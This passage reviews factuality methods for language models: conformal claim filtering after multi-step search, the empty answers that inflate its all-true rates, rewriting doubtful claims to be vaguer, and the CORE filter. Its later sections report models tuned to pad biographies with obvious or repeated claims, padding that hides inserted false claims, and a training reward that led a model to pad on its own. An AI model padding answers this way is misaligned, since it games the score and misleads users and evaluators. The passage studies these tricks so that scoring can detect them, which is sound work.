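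The wording of the reply also matters when no facts survive. Mohri and Hashimoto's merging step returns a message that the model lacks enough knowledge to answer, whereas the one Chen and colleagues used returns an empty string. A user could reasonably interpret the message as an abstention but the empty string as a malfunction.

*CiteGuard* applies abstention to individual claims, so an answer can omit some and still state others. It limits the share of kept claims that are unsupported, instead of requiring every claim to be supported. On Natural Questions and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it reduced that share from 28–31% to below 10% while keeping 86–92% of the supported claims. An empty answer also meets this standard, but a filter that keeps this many supported claims has to return one far less often.

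## Multi-step search, where most filtered answers were empty

Chen and colleagues gave the model a suitable text, but a working system has to find its own, which takes several searches for some questions. To say where the director of *The Third Man* was born, a program first has to find out that Carol Reed directed it. In September and October 2026, Muhammad Aimal Rehman and Chi-Kuang Yeh of Georgia State University released two studies of conformal filtering after this kind of search. Together, the studies tested twelve combinations of search method, model and dataset. In nine of them, filtering at a 95% target left more than half of the answers empty.

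### How the systems searched

In the September study, the search followed a fixed loop. After each search, the model rewrote the query using the documents it had found, and the loop ended after three searches or when a search returned nothing new. In the October study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, the model decided after each search whether to continue, again with a limit of three. Researchers call this agentic retrieval. The model can stop without having found enough evidence.

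After the search, the model wrote an answer, split it into claims and labelled each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counted as a success, so a harmless but irrelevant claim could make a whole answer fail.

Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in September, and GPT-6 Luna and the same Llama model in October.

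### A score that measures relevance

Both studies took their confidence score from Conformal-RAG, a filter that Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. The score uses cosine similarity. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. The score of a claim is

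max over documents of (similarity of document and query × similarity of document and claim),

or 0 if every product is negative. Suppose one document has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.6 to the claim, and another has 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.45, so the claim scores 0.48. A document that matches the claim closely but has little to do with the query adds little.

The score therefore favours relevant claims, which Feng and colleagues consider an advantage. One of their medical questions asks how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The claim that there is no exact wait time scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it. A claim that Britain's National Health Service considers a small amount of alcohol usually safe with the drug scored 0.472 and stayed. Feng and colleagues describe the deleted claim as factual but not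 relevant, although a patient who had asked how long to wait might consider it relevant.

Relevance is also different from support. "The Forth Bridge opened in 1980" and "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" would probably both have a high similarity to a page about the bridge, although the page supports only one of them.

Later searches complicate scoring because a document may match the query that found it much better than it matches the user's question. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, each document keeps its similarity to the query that first returned it. Suppose Carol Reed's page has a similarity of 0.4 to the original question, 0.8 to the follow-up query "Carol Reed birthplace" and 0.9 to the claim that Reed was born in Putney. The claim then scores 0.72, instead of the 0.36 it would score using the original question. This method penalizes facts less for taking two steps to find,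 but it can also give high scores to claims found through a mistaken search. If the model had searched for the birthplace of Orson Welles, who acted in the film, a claim that Welles was born in Kenosha could score just as high.

The score did well in Conformal-RAG's own tests, where GPT-4o wrote the answers. At an 85% target on the FActScore biographies, the filter removed only 8.9% of the claims, while a filter using the model's own confidence, without documents, removed 86.8%. Feng and colleagues note that at lenient targets their filter could keep essentially everything, because a model with documents makes fewer false claims before filtering. So the result doesn't show that the score is good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

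### Separating the blanks from the answers

If N is the non-empty rate, a share 1 − N of the answers is empty and counts as all true, so, as before,

all-true rate = 1 − N + N × (all-true rate among non-empty answers).

Rearranging this identity gives the rate that a reader of the non-empty answers would experience:

all-true rate among non-empty answers = 1 − (1 − all-true rate) / N.

The September results for GPT-4o-mini show how much the two rates can differ. At the 95% target on HotpotQA, the all-true rate was 97.20% and the non-empty rate was 10.80%. The 2.80% of answers that contained an unsupported claim were all non-empty, so about 74% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. On Natural Questions, the all-true rate was 96.43% and the non-empty rate was 9.70%, so about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. For every 100 questions in that dataset, roughly 90 answers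 were empty, six were fully supported and four contained an unsupported claim.

Without a filter, between 55.60% and 76.03% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset, a range that includes both 74% and 63%. A user of the filtered system would see an advertised all-true rate above 96%, but the answers they read would be about as reliable as unfiltered ones.

Rehman and Yeh report somewhat higher rates among the non-empty answers, 78.48% on HotpotQA and 71.72% on Natural Questions, because of how they averaged. They randomly divided each set of 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, did this 100 times, and averaged the results. For example, if one split leaves a single answer, which is fully supported, and another leaves nine, of which six are, the average of the two rates is 83%, but only seven of the ten answers (70%) are fully supported. The identity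 holds exactly within each split but only approximately for averages, so the figures of 74% and 63% are approximate too. Even by the higher figures, more than a fifth of the non-empty answers on HotpotQA and more than a quarter on Natural Questions contained an unsupported claim.

### What stricter targets cost GPT-6 Luna

GPT-6 Luna did better in October, although its results on Natural Questions show the same problem in a milder form. Multiplying the non-empty rate by the all-true rate among non-empty answers gives the approximate number of fully supported answers per hundred questions:

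| Target | Empty | Every claim supported | At least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| 85% | 37 | 52 | 11 |
| 90% | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| 92.5% | 64 | 31 | 5 |
| 95% | 83 | 15 | 2 |

Among the non-empty answers, the share that was fully supported rose from 65.33% without a filter to 89.14% at the 95% target, but the number of fully supported answers fell from about 65 to about 15.

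The 80% target looks worthwhile because it halves the number of flawed answers and loses only about three fully supported ones. Raising the target from 92.5% to 95% loses about fifteen fully supported answers to avoid three flawed ones. If an empty answer has no value, that increase makes sense only when a flawed answer does at least five times as much harm as a fully supported answer does good.

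The table still makes the filter look better than it is, because a fully supported answer may contain only part of the original. At the 95% target, 17.23% of the answers were non-empty, and the filter kept an average of 10.72% of each answer's claims, counting empty answers as zero. The non-empty answers therefore kept about 62% of their claims on average. Neither study measured whether the remaining claims still answered the question.

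The effect was milder on TriviaQA. GPT-6 Luna's fully supported answers fell from about 85 per hundred to 49 at the 95% target, and its flawed ones fell from 15 to 2. The filter worked much as intended with Llama 3.1 8B. Up to the 92.5% target, fully supported answers fell only from 67 to 64 per hundred, while flawed ones fell from 33 to 7. At the 95% target, they fell to 57 and 3. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* doesn't attribute the differences between datasets to a single cause.

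### Thirty calibration questions

Part of the loss at the 95% target comes from the size of the calibration set. With 30 calibration questions, Mohri and Hashimoto's rule gives position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉, or 30. The filter therefore uses the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, which is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set. One false claim that happens to resemble a relevant document can thus cause the filter to empty most answers to unrelated questions.

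A set this small also makes the filter stricter than the developer asked for. If all the safe thresholds differ, the 29th-lowest gives an expected all-true rate of 29/31, or 93.5%, and the 30th-lowest gives 30/31, or 96.8%. No rate in between is available, so a 95% target produces about 97%. The September results fit this, with all-true rates between 95.80% and 97.20%.

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, raising the threshold from the 29th value to the 30th cut the non-empty rate from 36% to 17%. A filter that delivered exactly 95% would probably have had a non-empty rate between those two. With 299 calibration questions, the 95% threshold would be the 285th-lowest value, so the 14 answers with the highest values could not raise it, however high their false claims scored.

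More calibration data would not have fully solved the problem. Even at the 90% target, where rounding hardly matters (28/31 is 90.3%), about half of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions were empty.

### A score that tracks support weakly

With a good confidence score, the share of supported claims should rise as the threshold rises. For comparison, the September study included a test with a single search, using Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, and there the share eventually fell:

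| Target | Claims kept | Supported share of the kept claims | All-true rate among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.40% | 90.34% | 76.61% |
| 85% | 52.96% | 91.32% | 82.87% |
| 90% | 41.25% | 91.01% | 85.16% |
| 92.5% | 25.82% | 88.99% | 86.98% |
| 95% | 11.10% | 86.67% | 88.51% |

When the target rose from 85% to 95%, the filter removed about four fifths of the claims it had kept, and the remaining claims were slightly less likely to be supported. The last column still rises because the answers got shorter and had fewer claims that could fail. Even with blank answers excluded, the all-true rate tends to be higher for shorter answers, so it can rise while individual claims become less likely to be supported.

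GPT-4o-mini did even worse on Natural Questions. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the non-empty rate from 64.60% to 9.70%, and the supported share of claims fell from 87.12% to 82.10%. The all-true rate among non-empty answers rose only from 70.28% to 71.72%.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. In September, the supported share rose clearly on TriviaQA with both models. In October, it rose at every step in all six combinations, though sometimes by very little. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the 80% target raised the share from 76.36% to 86.78%. Raising the target to 95% added only 3.4 more points, while claim retention fell from 62.95% to 10.72%.

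Short drafts may also have led to more empty answers. On TriviaQA without a filter, 87.63% of GPT-6 Luna's claims were supported and 85.33% of its answers were fully supported. Figures this close usually mean that most answers had only one or two claims, or that errors clustered in a few answers. If the filter deletes the only claim in an answer, nothing is left, whereas a long biography can lose half its claims and still be informative.

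### Sixty questions, split a hundred times

The sample of 60 questions limits the precision of all these figures. An unfiltered all-true rate of about 65% has a standard error of roughly six percentage points. Averaging over 100 splits does not reduce this error, because every split reuses the same 60 answers, scores and labels. Rehman and Yeh acknowledge that the splits are not independent runs of the system.

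The reuse matters most at the 95% target. In each set of 60 questions, one unsupported claim scores higher than all the other unsupported claims. In about half of the random splits, its question falls in the calibration half, and the claim sets the threshold for all 30 test questions. The filter then removes every unsupported claim from the test answers, along with every supported claim that scores below the threshold. A different set of 60 questions would have a different top unsupported claim, and the non-empty rate could change a lot. The fall in the supported share at strict targets could also come from one or two high-scoring unsupported claims. In the single-search test, only about six of the 30 test answers were non-empty at the 95% target.

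Each model also judged its own claims, so the two models' figures are not safe to compare. On Natural Questions without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 86.44% of its claims as supported, while GPT-6 Luna labelled 76.36% of its own as supported. GPT-6 Luna is much newer, so its lower figure seems more likely to reflect stricter grading than worse answers.

Comparisons between the search methods need the same caution. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and a 95% target, 21% of answers were non-empty after a single search, 22% after the fixed loop and 39% when the model controlled the search. The model's own choice of searches may have helped, but Rehman and Yeh did not design a matched comparison. They also chose only questions for which Wikipedia had usable evidence, and some questions in ordinary use would lack it.

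## Making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them

The filters described so far can only delete a doubtful claim, so an answer that consists of one doubtful claim ends up empty. Another remedy is to replace the claim with a vaguer one. Suppose a model writes that someone was born on 4 August 1961 but is unsure of the date. It could retreat along this chain:

1. born on 4 August 1961
2. born in 1961
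3. born in the twentieth century
4. was born

Each statement follows from the one before, so it is at least as likely to be true. For example, if the full date is right, the year is right too. Each statement is also less informative than the one before, and the last is certainly true but gives the reader no information.

### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

A test that accepts only the full date treats "born in 1961" as a mistake. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) proposes giving each question a list of correct answers instead, from the most specific to the coarsest. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry on the list. Its informativeness is

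e^(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the most specific entry it matches, or 0 if it matches none. An exact answer therefore scores 1, and each step down the list multiplies the score by the same factor. The larger λ is, the more a vague answer loses.

Suppose the four statements about the birth date have a 40%, 85%, 99% and 100% chance of being true. Multiplying each chance by the score for a match gives the expected informativeness:

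| Statement | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born on 4 August 1961 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| born in 1961 | 0.85 | 0.77 | **0.52** | 0.31 |
| born in the twentieth century | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| was born | **1.00** | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The best choice is different in every column. Making a claim one step vaguer is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of being true by more than e^λ, which is about 1.65 when λ is 0.5. At that value, going from the date to the year is worthwhile because it more than doubles the chance, but going from the year to the century isn't, because it raises the chance by only a sixth.

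When λ = 0, the score is just accuracy, so "was born" scores highest. In practice, nobody would list "was born" as a correct answer to a question about a birth date, so the list of correct answers limits how vague an answer can be. But someone has to write that list for every question, which is much harder for an open request such as "tell me about Ada Lovelace".

### How people choose

Psychologists studied this trade-off long before language models existed. Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) reported three studies in which participants ranked estimates of quantities by preference. If the true number is 160, "50 to 300" is correct and "140 to 150" is wrong, but many people prefer estimates like the second because they are close and more informative.

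Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that researchers should judge estimates as communication between those who give them and those who use them. This helps explain why people asked for a range they are nearly certain of tend to give one that is too narrow, since a range wide enough to be safe would be of little use to the listener. The same preference for precision is a reason for caution about letting users rate a model's answers, because they may reward a precise but slightly wrong answer over a vague but correct one.

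Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied how speakers choose how precise to be. People who want to avoid errors can withhold what they are unsure of or give a coarser answer. In the simplest model of this choice, they give the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. Someone who required 80% confidence would answer "1961" in the example above. A later paper, *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, tested people's memory of numbers in a fictitious eyewitness transcript immediately, after a day or after a week. Accuracy fell more slowly over time when participants could choose the level of detail than when they couldn't.

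Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that the simple model was incomplete because people also require a minimum of informativeness. Someone who knows little may have no answer that is both likely enough to be right and informative enough. Participants in that position often gave an answer they weren't confident in, although they were free to be as vague as they liked. If "don't know" was available, they could choose that instead. People therefore don't go all the way down the chain to "was born", because at some point they would rather guess or say nothing.

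### How Conformal Linguistic Calibration works

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a method that makes a language model's answers vaguer by a controlled amount. It produces the vaguer versions in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing and count each group. The most common answer is the starting point.
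3. Add other answers to form larger and larger sets, each containing the previous one.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.

The method expands each set by similarity rather than frequency. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020 and the others are 2016 and 2019, the method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more common than 2019. A short phrase can describe "2019 or 2020", but it is hard to write one that covers 2016 and 2020 while excluding 2019.

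A language model picks the most similar answers, several at a time to save computation. Suppose a set covers 35 of the 100 replies and the next target is 50, so it needs 15 more. If the remaining 65 replies contain 13 different answers, each answer covers five replies on average, so the method adds three answers.

The instructions for the fourth step give an example about the best footballer of all time. The set contains Pelé, Maradona and Messi but not Cristiano Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, so the resulting claim is that the best player comes from South America. Jiang and colleagues had to present each set as the beliefs of a person who might be mistaken, because otherwise the language model often described only the right answers in the set.

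The descriptions mostly matched their sets of answers. In a manual check of 53 descriptions, about 81% of the answers that fitted a description belonged to its set, and 91% of the answers in a set fitted its description.

### Setting the level of vagueness

The remaining choice is how many of the 100 replies a claim must cover. A threshold of 1 keeps the most common answer unchanged, and a threshold of 100 requires a claim that covers every reply. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, the method sets the threshold using calibration questions with known answers, but the statistics differ.

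Their proof requires that a stricter threshold never make a correct answer wrong. Here, a language model writes the vaguer claims, and they don't necessarily follow from the more specific ones, so an answer could be right at one threshold and wrong at a higher one. Jiang and colleagues therefore use Learn-Then-Test to check, separately for each threshold, whether the calibration errors are few enough to rule out a true error rate above the limit.

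Suppose the limit is 60%, and at a threshold of 70 the model gets 100 of 200 calibration questions wrong. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that if the true error rate were above 60%, a result this good would have a probability of at most

e^(−2 × 200 × (0.6 − 0.5)²) = e^(−4) ≈ 0.018.

The threshold would pass a test at the 5% level. With 108 errors instead of 100, the bound is 0.24 and the threshold fails. The paper uses a tighter bound, and testing many thresholds requires a further correction for chance. In return, the guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, because it restricts how often an unlucky calibration set can lead to an error rate above the limit.

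The method also has no equivalent of the empty answer, which automatically counts as a success for a deletion filter. Even a claim vague enough to cover all 100 replies can be false if none of them was close to the right answer. Some targets may therefore be unattainable, which will be apparent during calibration.

### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, generated the 100 replies, and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims. Another language model then graded each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the correct answer.

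Accuracy rose on both datasets as the claims became vaguer. The paper shows this only in graphs, with accuracy axes running from 10% to 50% for SimpleQA and from 30% to 70% for Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, the small model overtook GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%, but the comparison favors the small model because only GPT-4o had to give the exact answer. Since the SimpleQA axis ends at 50%, even very vague answers must often have been wrong.

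One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's original answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was the vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The claim became true only when it no longer mentioned a region.

To measure specificity, the researchers used conditional pointwise mutual information (CPMI), which is

−log P(claim | what the question already reveals).

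A claim's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so claims that are harder to guess score higher. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that someone was born in the twentieth century, with every day in it equally likely. The full birth date scores 11.2, the year 5.3, the century 0.7 and "was born" 0. A separate model estimated the probabilities, and the researchers replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the estimates would not draw on information about those people from the model's training data.

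On both datasets, average CPMI fell steadily as the threshold rose, staying between about 4 and 7 on the graphs. A one-point drop means a claim is about 2.7 times easier to guess. The researchers also tried asking Llama to make its answer vaguer until it was confident enough, but this gave no fine control, and the answers easily lost almost all their content.

The paper also compares vague answers with abstention, where the model declines a question if its most common reply is not common enough. Vague answers were much more accurate on SimpleQA. Results for abstention were also unstable at high abstention rates, probably because so few answers were left to average. But the comparison matches a model that declines 80% of the questions with vague claims that cover, on average, 80% of the sampled replies, and these need not be equally informative.

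A fairer comparison would count how much the reader learns. Suppose a model abstains on six of ten questions and answers the other four exactly and correctly, for a total informativeness of 4. With λ = 0.5, a model that answers all ten at the second level of detail, one step vaguer than exact, and gets nine right scores about 5.5. If it must go to the third level to get nine right, it scores only 3.3, which is less than the model that abstains.

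### Training a model to do it directly

Producing one short answer this way takes a hundred replies and several rounds of rewriting, so Jiang and colleagues used the results to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims in a single step. The training data came from 2,042 SimpleQA questions and 1,728 Natural Questions. Each example had an original claim, a required confidence level expressed in words (such as "would guess" or "are confident"), and the vaguer claim for that level. Two further versions of the training also taught the model to prefer the right level of vagueness over rewrites that were too vague or too specific.

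They tested the rewriters on claims from biographies. All the trained versions raised FActScore and followed the requested confidence levels better than the untrained model did. The calibration used short questions, however, so its guarantee does not carry over to biographies. The researchers also did not report specificity for this test, and a rise in FActScore alone could come from nearly empty claims. Their examples include both useful and useless rewrites:

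| Original claim | Rewritten to be "somewhat confident" | Rewritten to be "confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | unchanged | it is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | between the 1960s and 2000 | the date is uncertain or not specifically known |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals | any number from 0 to 143 | a positive integer |

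The Kadegaon rewrite uses vagueness well. The town is in the neighbouring Sangli district, so the original claim was false, but the rewrite is true and still tells the reader roughly where the town is, which deletion would not have done. The first rewrite about Imai, a Japanese film director, is also true, since he died in 1991. The second is false, because the date is well known and only the model was unsure of it. Saying that a cricketer has played a positive number of matches is true but uninformative, because it applies to every cricketer who has played.

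### Scores that cannot detect vagueness

Making a claim vaguer can leave it uninformative. Giving the number of Rackemann's matches as "a positive integer" avoids an empty answer but produces a vacuous one. A judge following the grading instructions for the SimpleQA experiment would still accept it, because the instructions are not to mark an answer down for being too general. The judge would also accept "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

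These instructions suit an experiment that measures specificity separately. If they were used for the only score, they would favour the last statement in every chain. Jiang and colleagues note that accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed level, and take this as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers. This is weak evidence, because a system could also reach 50% accuracy by answering "somebody" to half the questions and giving specific but wrong answers to the rest. The fall in CPMI is better evidence because it was gradual.

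Vagueness is also harder to notice than deletion. Deleting nine claims out of ten lowers claim retention to 10%, but rewriting the same nine until they are meaningless leaves both claim retention and the non-empty rate at 100%. FActScore's length penalty is also unchanged, because it only counts claims. Of the measures in the earlier sections, sufficient correctness would be best at detecting the problem, since nobody can infer a birth date from "was born". A developer who switches from deleting claims to rewriting them therefore needs new measures too.

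### When to be vague, delete or express doubt

The right choice depends on how the reader will use the answer. In the additive score from the first section, with a penalty of 1 for a false statement, that use determines the value of a true one. For someone who wants a rough idea of a person's age, a correct birth year might be worth 0.9 and a correct full date 1. With the chances used above, the year has an expected value of 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15, or about 0.62, and the full date has 0.40 − 0.60, or −0.20. Giving the year is therefore better than giving the full date or deleting the claim, which is worth 0.

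A birth year alone is useless to someone who has to enter a full date of birth on a form, so deleting the claim is better than giving either the year or the full date without a warning. Giving the full date with a warning that it needs checking would be better still. For a drug dose, "a moderate amount" may be true, but a patient could act on it, so a referral to a pharmacist would be safer.

Explicit doubt is also better than vagueness when the likely answers have little in common. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the question is which US city is the largest, and their method replaces "Los Angeles" with "a coastal city". This is true of New York, the largest by population, but it hardly answers the question, and "New York or possibly Los Angeles" would help more. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* gives a medical example in which the model assigns a 75% likelihood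 to deconditioning (poor fitness) and 25% to asthma. A doctor can use those numbers to choose a test. A vaguer claim covering both, such as "a condition that causes breathlessness", would probably only repeat what the patient had said.

Jiang and colleagues object that readers may not know what "likely" or "an 80% chance" means, and that a program that uses the answer may be unable to handle an uncertain statement. A vague claim avoids both problems but hides the uncertainty. A reader who sees "born in 1961" can't tell whether the model had low confidence in the exact date or omitted it for brevity.

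Explicit doubt also has to be attached to the answers most likely to be wrong, and models don't reliably do this unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without one. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures cover only hedges that models added on their own, so they aren't evidence against asking a model for a probability or training it to state one.

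Newer methods make claims vaguer in longer answers and combine this with abstention. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) splits a long answer into claims, writes several vaguer versions of each and estimates how likely each version is to be true. It then keeps the most specific version that passes a threshold, the same rule Goldsmith and colleagues described for people. A high threshold makes the text more reliable and less detailed, but a doubtful claim can still be kept in a vaguer form.

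*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to answer at the right level of detail from the start. For each question, the training target is the most specific answer that the model's knowledge supports, judged by whether its sampled replies agree and whether it recognises answers at different levels of detail when shown them. If the replies agree too little, the model is trained to abstain. All the models tested learned to adjust their level of detail, and did so on other datasets too. Like the "don't know" option in Ackerman and Goldsmith's experiments, abstention gives the model an alternative to a uselessly vague answer. Consistent replies can still be wrong, however, so a model that repeats the same wrong date in most of its replies could learn to state it in full.

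## Trivial and repeated claims that raise precision

A long answer can contain very little information if its claims are true of everybody or if it repeats one fact in different words. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) gives the example of a biography of the footballer Adil Rami that scored 81.5% on FActScore. When a prompt asked instead for paraphrases of something obviously true about Rami, the answer scored 100% with claims that he is a professional football player, is in a football squad and plays in a league.

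Adding a claim raises an answer's precision if the claim is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. Obvious claims are certain to be true, so padding an answer with them raises its precision. Padding also lets an answer avoid FActScore's penalty for short answers.

### Tuning models to state the obvious

To see how far a model could raise its precision with such claims, Jiang and colleagues selected 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages and set aside 112 for testing. They wrote sample texts about five people in two styles. The obvious style consists of claims that a person exists, has a name and can move. The repetitive style restates one easy fact, so the sample for the actor Kalki Koechlin is twenty sentences stating that Koechlin is Indian.

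The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate the samples for the other people. They then tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, on the results. After tuning, the models responded to an ordinary request for a biography with text in one of these styles.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
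| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Both models are long out of date, but the trick exploits the score, so it would work with any model. Without CORE, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies with output that contained almost no information. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

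CORE is a filter that stops obvious and repeated claims from counting toward an answer's score. GPT-2 scored 0.68% with the filter, which suggests that an answer gets zero when none of its claims count. Mistral's biographies made up of obvious claims still scored 36.2%, presumably because they included some real facts.

The researchers also tested medical answers using SAFE, which scores answers by checking their claims through web search. Normal answers scored 83.4%, obvious ones barely higher at 83.6%, and repetitive ones 87.3%. With CORE, the scores fell to 71.3% for normal answers, 4.23% for obvious ones and 1.76% for repetitive ones. Normal answers lost twelve points, compared with about four for biographies, so either they contained more padding or the filter made more errors on their claims.

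VeriScore, a stricter claim splitter, removes part of the problem by extracting only claims that someone could verify. On questions about places, it scored obvious answers at 67.4%, well below the 78.7% for normal answers, but repetitive answers still scored slightly higher than normal ones, at 78.9%. CORE lowered the scores to 5.1% for obvious answers and 12.7% for repetitive ones.

Models can also learn to pad their answers even when no one intends it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a training reward for precision and detail led to more general statements that were less relevant to the question.

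### Covering up false claims

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from Mistral's normal biographies and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a false claim with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims back into biographies, and the researchers added sentences from the model tuned to state the obvious.

| | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
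| Original biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| With false claims inserted | 47.7% | 41.0% |
| Plus 2 obvious sentences | 50.4% | 41.5% |
| Plus 6 obvious sentences | 54.2% | 42.1% |
| Plus 10 obvious sentences | 57.0% | 42.2% |

Adding six obvious sentences was enough to bring the corrupted biographies back to the originals' score, and adding ten put them three points above it. Repetitive sentences worked almost as well, passing the original score after eight. With CORE, neither kind of padding raised the corrupted biographies' score above 43.1%.

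The amount of padding needed follows from the definition of precision. If an answer has n claims and precision p, raising it to q takes

n(q − p)/(1 − q)

extra true claims. A thirty-claim biography therefore needs about four to get from 47.7% to 54.0%. Hiding errors in an accurate answer takes more. In the culture and entertainment domain, where the clean answers scored 81.5% and the corrupted ones 72.4%, the formula gives about fifteen claims for a thirty-claim answer. The real padding was less efficient, and the score there recovered only after between 40 and 50 added sentences.

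### How CORE chooses which claims count

CORE runs after the claim splitter and before the fact-check. It changes only the score, so the answer itself stays as it was. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims with whatever splitter the precision score normally uses.
2. Test whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since splitters sometimes add things.
3. Test every pair of claims. If one entails the other, at most one of the two may count.
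4. Give each claim a weight according to how surprising it is.
5. Choose the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight.
6. Check only those claims against the source, and calculate precision as usual.

The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | facts true of anyone in the domain).

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme later used the same quantity to measure how specific their vaguer claims were. For biographies, the list of background facts has nine entries, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A developer can write such a list by hand or generate it with a language model.

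A small language model estimates the probability of the claim given each background fact separately, and CORE uses the highest of these estimates. It then subtracts a small constant, so a claim that is certain anyway gets a slightly negative weight and drops out. An entailment model provides a second check, meant to give no weight to any claim that follows from a background fact. (As printed in the paper's appendix, the formula for this check does the opposite and removes the weight of every other claim. Anyone implementing CORE from the paper should correct it.)

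Step 5 is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which each decision is a whole number. Here x is 1 for a claim that counts and 0 for one that doesn't:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse,

and (chosen claims that follow from their sentences) / (all chosen claims) ≥ p.

The last condition allows for some mistakes by the entailment model. If p is 0.8, the set may include one claim that fails the test in step 2 for every four that pass.

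### An example with three claims

Suppose the splitter produces three claims about Rami, with the following assumed probabilities for a person about whom we know only the background facts:

| Claim | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rami is a person | 1 | 0 |
| Rami is a footballer | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Rami is a footballer who has played for AC Milan | 0.00005 | 9.9 |

Each claim entails the ones above it, so CORE can count only one of the three, and it selects the claim about AC Milan. If all claims had equal weight, the three would tie and CORE might keep "Rami is a person" instead.

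If all three claims are true, precision is 3/3 without CORE and 1/1 with it. If Rami had never played for AC Milan, precision would be 2/3 without CORE and 0/1 with it, because CORE excludes the two easy claims that would otherwise raise the score. Paraphrases of "Rami is a footballer" entail each other, so CORE would count twenty of them at most once.

CORE chooses the claims before anyone checks whether they are true, so a specific false claim can displace a general true one. Suppose an answer gives the right year of birth but the wrong day, and the splitter lists the full date and the year as separate claims. Ordinary precision is 1/2, but CORE keeps only the full date, so its score is 0. The scores in the previous section that accept answers at several levels of detail would give some credit for the year.

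The choice is less obvious when a claim has two halves that don't entail each other. CORE counts the combined claim instead of the halves only if

P(whole) < P(first half) × P(second half),

which means that each half makes the other less likely. This is a defence against a model that lists every possibility to be sure of including the right one. In the paper's example, an answer says that a coin landed heads and tails, and the splitter lists the whole statement and both halves. The whole is impossible, so it has an enormous weight and counts alone, for a score of 0. Counting the halves would have given 50%.

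The defence works only if the splitter produces the combined claim. If the model wrote "heads" and "tails" in separate sentences, the splitter might list only those two claims. Neither entails the other, so both would count and the score would be 50% again.

### Padding that the splitter adds

Trivial claims can also come from the splitter, even if nobody has tuned the model to produce them. FActScore's splitter deliberately breaks a sentence into successively weaker claims. Mistral's ordinary answer about North Sentinel Island became a list of 80 claims. The list includes the claim that coconuts are a resource on the island, the claim that the islanders consume them, and the fragment "Despite the risks." Jiang and colleagues report that filtering this list changed the answer's precision by more than 80%.

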